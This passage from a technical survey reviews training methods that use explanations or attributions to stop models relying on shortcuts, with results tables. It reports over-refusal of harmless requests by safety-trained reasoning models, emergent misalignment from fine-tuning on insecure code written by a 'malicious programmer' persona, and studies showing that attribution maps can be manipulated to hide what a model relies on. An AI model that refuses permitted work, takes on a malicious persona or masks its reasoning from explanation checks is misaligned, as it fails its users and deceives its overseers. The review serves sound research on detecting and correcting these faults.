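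A model's written reason may not reflect how it chose the label, because the loss rewards a plausible reason and a correct label but does not require the label to depend on the reason. Suppose every offensive post in the training data mentions a username. A model could write a sensible reason based on the post's content and then choose the label from the username. Or the username could lead the model to decide on "offensive" before it writes anything, and the reason would then justify that decision. Both models can fit the training data as well as one that bases its label on the content. Ludan and colleagues do not claim that the written reasons are faithful, and use them only as a training signal.

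One of their tests shows that part of the benefit doesn't depend on the content of the explanations. For CREAK and e-SNLI, they gave each training example an explanation taken from another example with the same label, so it was unrelated to the input. Accuracy on the skewed data still rose by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 points for the correct explanations. They suggest that having to write any explanation may distract the model from the cue.

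The average correlation between cue and prediction on CREAK was lower with shuffled reasons (0.12) than with correct ones (0.25) because correlations of opposite sign partly cancelled. With shuffled reasons, the correlations were 0.46 for length, 0.32 for tense and −0.43 for the cluster. A model whose answers consistently go against a cue still depends on it, so the lower average does not show that shuffled reasons reduced reliance on the cues more than correct ones did.

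A language model can write most of the explanations. Ludan and colleagues started with 10 human-written examples and had GPT-3 write the rest, showing it the correct label each time. Accuracy on skewed data rose by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI with these explanations, and by 10.0 and 13.1 points with human-written ones.

### Attribution to training examples

An explanation can identify which training examples pushed a model towards its answer, rather than which words in the input mattered. This is useful when the model relies on a shortcut such as text length, which isn't tied to any particular word. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) turned scores of each training example's influence into a training objective.

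They measure the influence of a training example z on another example p, called the probe, by comparing the gradients of their losses with respect to the model's weights:

I(z, p) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(p) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(p)‖).

If the gradients point the same way, a small training step on z also reduces the loss on p, and the score is close to 1. Dividing by the lengths stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating.

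Suppose the task is to tell long sentences from short ones, and a prefix word usually gives the answer away. For a long probe sentence with the prefix "Positive", a long training sentence should be equally helpful whether its own prefix is "Positive" or "Negative". If sentences with the same prefix have more influence, the model is probably using the prefix. Han and Tsvetkov therefore draw k examples Aᵢ with the probe's label and prefix, and k examples Bᵢ with the same label but a different prefix, and minimise

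J = (mean of I(Aᵢ, p) − mean of I(Bᵢ, p))².

Training alternates between the ordinary loss L and this loss J. With learning rate η, each cycle consists of m steps of θ ← θ − η∇L followed by n steps of θ ← θ − η∇J. Because J contains gradients with respect to the weights, computing ∇J requires second derivatives, as the input-gradient penalty does.

Embedding tuning, a version that needs less compute, uses only the gradient for the final layer's weights for the correct class. This gradient is a multiple of h, the vector that BERT passes to the final layer, so the influence score reduces to the cosine similarity between the two examples' h vectors. If h has one coordinate for length and one for the prefix, a probe at (1, 1) has a similarity of 1 with another example at (1, 1) and 0 with one at (1, −1), which gives J = 1. If training shrinks the prefix coordinate to a tenth of its size, the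 second similarity rises to 0.98 and J falls to 0.0004. The effect is much like that of the contrastive loss that Yang and colleagues used to pull together images of waterbirds on land and on water.

Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions while fine-tuning a pretrained BERT model, so these experiments also concern prevention. In the length task, the prefix agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,500 training sentences and half the test sentences. In a grammar task, the model had to recognise whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but the position of "the" and "a" also indicated the correct label in 99.7% of the training sentences. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The adversarial baseline trains BERT so that a second classifier cannot recover the cue from BERT's representation.

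| Training | Length task | Grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| Influence tuning | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Prefix removed from the data | 85.0 | not tested |

Both methods significantly outperformed ordinary training. Han and Tsvetkov also claim that their method significantly outperforms adversarial training, but their reported tests only compare each method with ordinary training.

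The method also needs labels for the cue. Influence tuning still reached 78.2% on the length task and 81.7% on the grammar task when only 5% of the training examples had them. These averages exclude runs that failed to learn the training data, which could be up to two of the five. On the grammar task, influence tuning reached 93.6% with labels on half the examples but 88.2% with labels on all of them, so differences of a few points may be noise.

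In the length task, the influence gap between the two groups fell almost to zero after every round of influence steps, then grew again during the next 50 ordinary steps. By the end of training, it was 0.035, compared with 0.093 without the correction and 0.019 for a model that never saw the prefixes. Ordinary training kept restoring part of the model's dependence on the prefix because the prefix still predicted the label. Correcting the model once and then resuming ordinary fine-tuning on the same data could therefore undo much of the correction.

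### Finding the fault in the weight update

Influence tuning requires knowing the cue in advance. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to find spurious correlations without labels by examining how fine-tuning changes the weights. They mainly apply this to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

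They attribute the broad misalignment to how the datasets are built. The insecure-code examples came from a language model instructed to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Each example therefore teaches both a task and a malicious persona, and the persona can affect answers on any subject. They cite an earlier experiment that presented the same insecure code as teaching material, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

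Their method is called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) and uses two LoRA runs:

1. The engineer fine-tunes the pretrained model in the ordinary way, fault included. This produces an update ΔW for each weight matrix.
2. A singular value decomposition splits each ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. The vector v is the input to which the update responds most strongly, and u is the direction it writes to the output in response.
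3. The engineer discards the first run's weights, keeps u and v, and fine-tunes again from the pretrained model. At every step, the method replaces each matrix's gradient g with

g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ.

In a two-by-two matrix with u = v = (1, 0), the product uvᵀ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The method sets the top-left entry of every gradient to zero and leaves the other three entries unchanged, so a pretrained weight of 0.7 in that corner stays at 0.7. Fine-tuning cannot strengthen this connection, but it also does not remove whatever use the pretrained model already made of it.

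GRASP constrains the update instead of adding a loss term. Among all updates δ that satisfy uᵀδv = 0, it uses the one closest to the ordinary gradient. It therefore doesn't require tuning an explanation weight λ or computing second derivatives, and most of the extra computation comes from training twice. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, partly because the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients before applying them. In one test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured how much of each weight update lay along the blocked pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.718 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP.

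### When the strongest pattern is the fault

The strongest pattern in the update is the unwanted trait only under certain conditions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task is varied, so its effect on the weights is spread over many directions of similar strength. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability.
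- The combination of trait and task surprises the pretrained model, so the trait produces much larger gradients than the task.

Under these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how well u and v match the trait's true directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Let a be the average strength of the trait's gradient, m the size of the task's average gradient and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Apart from a noise term that shrinks with more data, the match is at least

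1 − 2m / (a√r).

If the trait's gradient is five times as large as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the gradients are equally large and the task is spread over only four directions, the lower bound on the match is zero, which guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe this as a strength, since the theorem does not apply when a trait is unsurprising. But the algorithm still finds and blocks the strongest pattern, which may be the task itself if the task is simple. They recommend inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, which requires a person to interpret a pair of vectors for each of several hundred matrices.

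The three tests used datasets for which the assumptions seemed plausible, and found a clear gap between the strongest pattern and the second. In two of the tests, the strongest was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the second. This gap shows that one pattern dominates, but not what that pattern represents. Better evidence of that comes from how the model's behaviour changes when the method blocks the pattern.

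### The insecure-code test

For this test, they fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it eight general questions 100 times each and had a language model judge the answers. The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 new coding prompts, so a higher score means the model learned the intended task better. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

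The table gives the rate of misalignment both with and without incoherent answers. The activation-ablation baselines (CAFT) remove selected directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. The "labelled direction" version uses the same gradient projection as GRASP, but with a concept direction computed from answers that a judge marked as aligned or misaligned.

| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
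|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Activation ablation (CAFT-PCA) | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Activation ablation (CAFT-SAE) | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed the measured misalignment under both protocols, which is impressive for a method that uses no labels. It is less clear how serious the misalignment was, because the original rate was 4.0% under one protocol and 59.1% under the other. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the test used only eight questions, so it could miss misalignment on other subjects.

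GRASP needed three epochs to reach a task score of 92.3%, while the ordinary run reached 93.9% in about two. After two epochs, it scored 86.2%, slightly below one of the activation-ablation baselines. These figures exclude the first run, which is used only to find the pattern.

### The fault can return

With the labelled direction, misalignment largely disappeared after one epoch but returned during the second, rising from 1.0% to 9.8% of all answers. The task score rose from 78.8% to 93.6% over the same epoch. An engineer who stopped testing after the first epoch would have thought the correction had worked.

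Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the fault's return to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona. Suppose two directions can carry it, and the loss falls ten times as fast along the first as along the second. Ordinary training mostly uses the first. If a constraint blocks that direction, using the second still reduces the loss, and the model's use of it grows slowly, so the fault reappears later. The comment classifier switched from "Muslim" to "mosque" in a similar way. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report finding the new directions. The labelled direction may instead have matched the persona poorly from the start.

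GRASP showed no such return after three epochs, possibly because it blocks the pattern that training had favoured separately in each of 448 weight matrices. But three epochs is a short test, and the results table includes no repeated runs or confidence intervals. In principle, training can still use other directions when a constraint blocks one, so engineers should keep testing behaviour throughout fine-tuning.

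### Medical advice and political lean

The other two tests used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The first test trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 2.7% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. With at most 800 answers per model, these rates amount to roughly 22 and 4 misaligned answers.

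A language model also rated, from 0 to 5, how closely answers to medical questions followed the instructions behind the dataset. GRASP and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 2.28. A version of activation ablation using the direction from the method's first run scored higher, at 2.85, but left 1.3% of general answers misaligned. Ablating the direction only when running the finished model reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions. On these figures, GRASP is a good compromise but is not the best on either measure.

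For the political test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 3,407 selected Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then had it continue 600 prompts on unrelated subjects such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o judged the political lean of the continuations and, separately, the substance of the model's financial advice on a scale from 0 to 5.

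| Model | Right-leaning score | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Activation ablation during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activation ablation when running | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed a little over half of the rightward shift. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report that it improved financial performance, but only compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The model gave more substantial financial advice, with less political drift, before any fine-tuning, so the test is a weak example of preserving what a model gains from its training data.

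GPT-4o's labels count as 1 for right-leaning text, 0 for left-leaning text and 0.5 for neutral or mixed text. If the reported score is the average of these values, a model that was always neutral would score 0.5, so the rise from 0.336 to 0.473 could partly reflect fewer left-leaning texts. GPT-4o also selected the training posts by political lean, so any consistent error in its classifications would affect both the training data and the test.

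In all three tests, GRASP starts again from the pretrained model. An engineer who has only the faulty fine-tuned model, without the original weights or the training data, cannot use GRASP.

### Using attribution to choose training data

Attributions can also guide what goes into the training data, without appearing in the loss. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Safety training teaches these models to refuse harmful requests, but they often refuse harmless ones that contain words like "exploit". Their refusals can also depend on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every request.

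One method for finding the words that trigger refusals takes a harmful request that the model refuses, masks one token at a time, and measures the change in the average log-probability of the refusal. Scoring a request with L tokens takes L + 1 forward passes and no gradients. The method holds the model's reasoning text fixed, so the score misses any effect a word has by changing the reasoning.

GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, such as a question about defending against an exploit. The requests go into the training data, paired with helpful answers. For the template, Liu and colleagues do add a loss term, which trains the model to give the same safe answer when it can't attend to the template.

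The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards safe answers, with the corrected version. Each cell gives the ordinary result first. Defence is the percentage of harmful requests the model resisted, averaged over three test sets. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Defence with template | Defence without template | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
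|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.9 / 97.1 | 93.4 / 93.4 | 74.3 / 31.0 | 63.9 / 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.5 / 95.0 | 87.9 / 91.3 | 42.3 / 20.3 | 73.9 / 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.6 / 98.3 | 86.1 / 92.9 | 34.0 / 18.7 | 77.7 / 78.5 |

The correction roughly halved refusals of harmless requests in all three models and slightly improved reasoning. Its effect on template dependence was less consistent. Liu and colleagues measure this dependence by the gap between defence with and without the template. The gap shrank in every model, but in the 7B model only because defence with the template got worse.

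They also tested how much the attribution itself contributed, using supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model on the new data without the template loss. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 48.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words reduced this to 35.3%, and choosing the words by attribution reduced it to 28.0%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding harmless requests, regardless of how the words were chosen. Choosing words by attribution also weakened the defence against harmful requests less, to 85.9%, compared with 80.2% for random words and 90.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

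Correcting one shortcut also strengthened another. After reinforcement learning with the new data but no template loss, the 7B model refused fewer harmless requests, but its template gap grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points. The model apparently relied more on the template because the keywords had become less useful.

### Auditing preference data and adjusting the reward

Many developers end a language model's training with preference data, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. The model learns to produce responses like the better ones, including any incidental features they tend to share. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for these features before training.

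They use a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that Chen and colleagues trained, to break down a model's activations into features, many of them recognisable concepts. They group features that often occur together, and group response pairs by subject. For each combination of feature group and subject, they measure how much more often the features appear in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and compare that difference with the one in the rest of the dataset. A language model describes the groups, and a person decides which tendencies are undesirable.

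To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its responses before and after training. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes across feature groups (R² = 0.9). Predictions from a second method, which predicts changes in response to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The audit found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. It also found rarer problems, such as flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects.

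One way to stop the model from learning a tendency is to subtract a score for it from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response and s the strength of the unwanted concept, as measured from the model's activations. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where β controls how far the model may move. If bold text adds 1 to the reward and β is 1, a response becomes 2.7 times as likely just because it contains bold text. Subtracting 1 for bold text removes that advantage. The formula looks like a task loss with an explanation penalty, but s measures what the response contains, whereas an attribution penalty targets what the model relied on to produce it.

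Bhalla and colleagues compared this reward correction with filtering the data, shifting the model's activations during training, and adding a training-only prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They tested safety on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only the reward correction increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without increasing refusals of harmless ones. They left out the prompt method because it gave no consistent improvement.

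Shifting activations towards refusal on the preferred responses worked poorly. After training, the refusal direction had less effect on the model, so the model had apparently learned to compensate for the shift. Shifting activations on the rejected responses instead worked better.

Their formatting experiment shows how hard it is to remove one concept without affecting related concepts. They tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emoji, and counted every kind with a simple text search. Most corrections reduced the other kinds too. Corrections based on sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the target less.

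The rarer problems were harder to correct. For each of four such problems, Bhalla and colleagues report only the best intervention, which favours the method. Even so, the improvement was statistically significant only for the invented links. Another of the four was a tendency to write objectionable fan fiction, which training still made somewhat more likely after they filtered out examples of it. They suspect that related examples elsewhere in the data had the same effect. The original model had seen many examples of such fiction in an earlier stage of training, so the preference data only had to strengthen an existing tendency.

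## Does a corrected explanation mean a corrected model?

In many of the repairs described so far, such as the band-aid correction by Pahde and colleagues, the explanation improved much more than the model's behaviour. An engineer who looked only at the attribution maps would have overrated these repairs.

Plausibility, faithfulness and behaviour need separate tests. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with a person's mask. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well it agrees with the model's computation. If an explanation is faithful, changing a high-scoring pixel affects the output more than changing a low-scoring one. Behaviour is whether the model still answers correctly once the shortcut disappears or stops predicting the label. The table applies all three to a skin-lesion classifier.

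| What the classifier uses | Where the map points | Plausible | Faithful | Right without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | The lesion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A band-aid | The band-aid | No | Yes | No |
| A band-aid | The lesion | Yes | No | No |
| The lesion | A band-aid | No | No | Yes |
| A camera's colour cast on the lesion | The lesion | Yes | Yes | No |

A loss that compares the map with a mask measures only plausibility, because it is low whenever the map covers the lesion, even in the two cases where the classifier fails.

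### How the loss can fall without a repair

An explanation loss does not restrict how training changes the weights to lower it. A deep network, unlike a linear model, can change its gradient at the training images while its outputs stay almost the same.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output on every realistic input and whose gradient map nearly matches the target. This is possible because realistic inputs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Training fixes the outputs on that surface but not the slopes in directions that leave it, and almost all directions do. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of D = 150,528 numbers, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, say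 d = 1,000. On a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the target is then at most d/D, or about 0.007.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add

1000 · (0.4 · income − tax)

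to the score without changing any decision, because the bracket is always zero. The weights are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1000. For a man with an income of 1, the contributions of gender, income and tax are 0.9, 400.1 and −400, which still add up to 1. Gender's share of the total absolute attribution has dropped from 90% to 0.1%, although gender affects the decision exactly as before. Any explanation loss based on shares has this weakness, because large contributions that cancel out can hide a small one that does not.

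For deep networks, Anders and colleagues find the second classifier by training. Their loss has one term that keeps the outputs close to the original ones and another that pulls the explanation map towards the target. An engineer who fine-tunes a model with a mask and a term that preserves its predictions minimises much the same loss. If every training image contains the shortcut, that loss doesn't reward a real repair over a change to the map alone.

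The task loss may even favour the false repair. In the earlier example with two weights, the error on the training data rose before it fell. A network that changes only its gradients avoids this temporary rise. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but experiments would have to show whether training produces it.

### Fine-tuning that changes little except the map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this on purpose in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet with the usual sum of a task loss and λ times an explanation loss. One version of the explanation loss rewarded high attribution on the frame of every image and low attribution elsewhere. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The middle columns show the percentage of 10,000 validation images on which each type of map shifted to the frame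 by their criterion.

| Map used in fine-tuning | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 73.0 |

They put the loss of top-1 accuracy at around two points. Across all their manipulations it ranged from 0.2 to 3.1.

Another version penalised attribution on the pixels that the original map had ranked highest. A repair penalty does the same when the shortcut ranks highest. In DenseNet121, this version changed the Grad-CAM maps of 98.3% of the images and lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.1%. To test whether the network had stopped using those pixels, Heo, Joo and Moon altered pixels step by step and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they followed the ranking in the original map, the manipulated network deteriorated almost exactly as the original network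 did, so it was still using the old evidence. When they followed the new map, it deteriorated more slowly than when they picked pixels at random, so the new map was a worse guide to that evidence than random selection.

They report this check for only one combination of network and manipulation. The penalised pixels also often contained the object itself, so they were still useful for the task. A shortcut that isn't needed for the task should be easier to remove.

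### A four-way test of ordinary objectives

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares four explanation-based objectives, none intended to deceive, on plausibility, faithfulness, accuracy under a shift, and reliance on the shortcut when it appears alone.

Their images show items of clothing pasted at random positions onto small photographs, and the task is to assign each item to one of ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the top-left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, and in 10% of the shifted test set, which is chance level.

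The study used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Both networks learned the task with the objective in place from the start, so this tests whether the objective prevents a fault rather than repairs an existing one. The table describes the four objectives and their effects on the ResNet18.

| Objective | What it adds to the loss | Accuracy on the shifted test set | Agreement with the object mask |
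|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification error on the object against a plain background | Clearest gains | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | A penalty on confident answers when a disc covers the object | Rarely better | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Attribution outside the object | Small, inconsistent gains | Strong gains |
| Alignment | Mismatch between the attribution map and the mask | Small, inconsistent gains | Strong gains |

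Training on object-only images raised average accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 percentage points. The two attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

Object-only training helped most with coloured squares and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It helped less with colour casts, because cutting out the object does not remove the tint from it. No objective made a noteworthy difference when the training data had no shortcut. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined, though Dembinsky and colleagues reused the settings they had found for each objective alone and did not tune the combination.

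They also tested the networks on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. Object-only training shifted the ResNet18 towards the object most reliably, again mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. But this comparison favours object-only training, because its training images and the object-only test images both show the object on a background of the dataset's mean colour. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with such images.

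### Faithfulness does not settle the matter

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in 20 steps of 5%. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps with the most important pixels going first, and 0 otherwise. Let Lᵢ be the same with the least important pixels going first. With n steps in all, the score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

The score is high if removing the top-ranked pixels quickly changes the answer and removing the bottom-ranked ones does not. The cubic factor gives the early steps the most weight.

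A network that relies on the coloured square can score very well, because a map that highlights the square is faithful to the network's behaviour. Improving that behaviour did not reliably raise the score. With the 95% background shortcut, object-only training improved accuracy on the shifted test set and increased reliance on the object, but the score fell for all six explanation methods tested. With the 95% square, the combined objective improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the maps to the object, but the score also fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour had.

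The area the evidence covers may also affect the score. Suppose two maps rank pixels perfectly. If all the evidence sits in a small square, the answer changes at the first step and the score is about 5.5. If the evidence is spread over a shirt and the answer changes only at the fifth, the score is about 2.3. A network that switches from relying on a square to relying on an object could therefore get a lower score with an equally faithful map.

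How far the accuracy gains can be trusted depends on how λ was chosen. According to the main text, it was set to the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set itself, although the appendix says validation data was used. If none of the five values had any effect and each result varied by about one point by chance, the best of the five would still show an average gain of about 1.2 points. Most of the 1.6-point gain from attribution penalties could therefore be due to chance. The same five values were tried for all four objectives, so the contrast with object-only training is more reliable than the size of either gain.

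The pretrained transformer led to the same general conclusions, but it started out more accurate and had less room to improve. This makes its results the less informative half of the evidence for a study of pretrained models.

### Better behaviour without a better map

A model's behaviour can also improve while its saliency map stays poor. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of chest X-rays, with the extra loss terms active throughout training. In the first set, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second, the task was to recognise pneumonia, the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the diagnosis, and boxes marked the diseased areas. Each correlation held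 for 90% of the training cases and was reversed in the test data.

They compared several ways of using the masks. One trained only on images in which they had shuffled the pixels outside the mask. Another, ActDiff, adds a penalty inside the network,

λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖,

where o is the output of a late layer, so that shuffling the background should leave that layer unchanged. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. The table gives the AUC on the reversed test data, followed by the overlap between the mask and the top-ranked pixels of an integrated-gradients map (their intersection divided by their union).

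| Training | Enlarged heart, hospital shortcut | Pneumonia, view shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Shuffled background only | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

On the pneumonia images, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. GradMask had one of the two highest overlaps but ranked patients no better than chance. But on an artificial task with a box in the corner of each image, overlap and AUC rose together. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation in real images may not always be confined to one part of the image. The direction of the beam also changes how the lungs look, so a network can detect it from inside the mask.

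The pneumonia overlaps are too low to rank the methods with confidence. If the boxes covered a tenth of each image, a random map would score about 0.05. These results show that a model can behave better even with poor maps, but they are weak evidence that ActDiff made the maps worse. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large shifts.

### Random masks as a control

The masks may not be the reason accuracy improves on a shifted test set. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about a banana. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this habit because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training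 and test sets.

Both methods fine-tune a trained model so that its gradients are largest in the regions people consider relevant. HINT trains the model to rank the regions as people do. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does, or when the most important region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. Because both methods start from a trained model, the study by Shrestha and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of repair. They repeated the fine-tuning with random importance scores and with reversed scores, which trained the model to focus on irrelevant regions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on the training set and then on the test set.

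| Scores used in fine-tuning | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 84.0 / 40.1 | 84.0 / 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 / 48.2 | 75.9 / 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 / 48.0 | 75.7 / 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 / 48.1 | 70.0 / 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9 / 48.1 | 69.6 / 49.2 |

Wrong and random scores worked as well as human ones. The differences were not statistically significant and, at 0.2 points or less, were too small to matter much. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss simply disrupted what the model had learned, including its tendency to guess from the question. A loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including right answers, had the same effect. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy without any information about regions.

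Training with the human scores improved the explanations. Models trained this way based more of their correct answers on a relevant region than the other versions did, though the share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. The content of the scores therefore affected the explanations but not the accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that these experiments did not test the idea fairly, because many of the training and test questions concern things missing from the model's input, and no amount of guidance could help the model answer them from the right region. On one dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked 2.6. This could explain why human scores were no better than random ones. It does not restore support for the original claims about HINT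 and SCR, since their gains still appeared without useful scores.

### When the masks do matter

A method that uses the masks better can pass the same control. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) developed the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested. The table shows results for a question-answering model on artificial scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's and the annotators' importance scores, multiplied by 100.

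| Objective | Accuracy, usual answers | Accuracy, shifted answers | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency, random regions | 71.7 | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency, human regions | 71.9 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| All four | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 |
| All four, random masks | 69.7 | 33.3 | not reported |

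With random masks, the combined objective did worse than ordinary training, so its gain depended on the human masks. Ying and colleagues chose their settings using data with the usual answers, so a method that merely disrupted the model had no advantage. Two datasets of real photographs showed the same pattern. On LXMERT, a pretrained model, the gain on shifted answers was only about one point.

The most accurate model had less plausible explanations than the ordinary one. But alignment alone improved accuracy as much as training on the relevant regions. This conflicts with the 2026 study, in which attribution penalties had a weak effect, possibly because these models receive a short list of detected objects instead of pixels. A gradient for a whole object may reflect the object's influence better than gradients for thousands of pixels.

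A plausible explanation seems to be informative only if it is also faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did. The evidence for this is correlational. Across 4 million predictions, those with highly plausible and faithful explanations were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with faithful but implausible ones. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

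*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also reports that aligning predictions and explanations together improves both performance under domain shifts and the faithfulness of the explanations. Such gains are possible, but an engineer cannot assume from the evidence that they will occur with a new objective or a different kind of shortcut.

### Do better objectives close the gap?

One response is to train on attributions that are harder to manipulate. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface of realistic data. In the bank example, this turns the weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) into about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender again has the largest weight. For photographs, someone has to estimate the surface first. The projection also can't reveal a shortcut if the model's output is flat around images with a patch and around images without one, but jumps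 in between.

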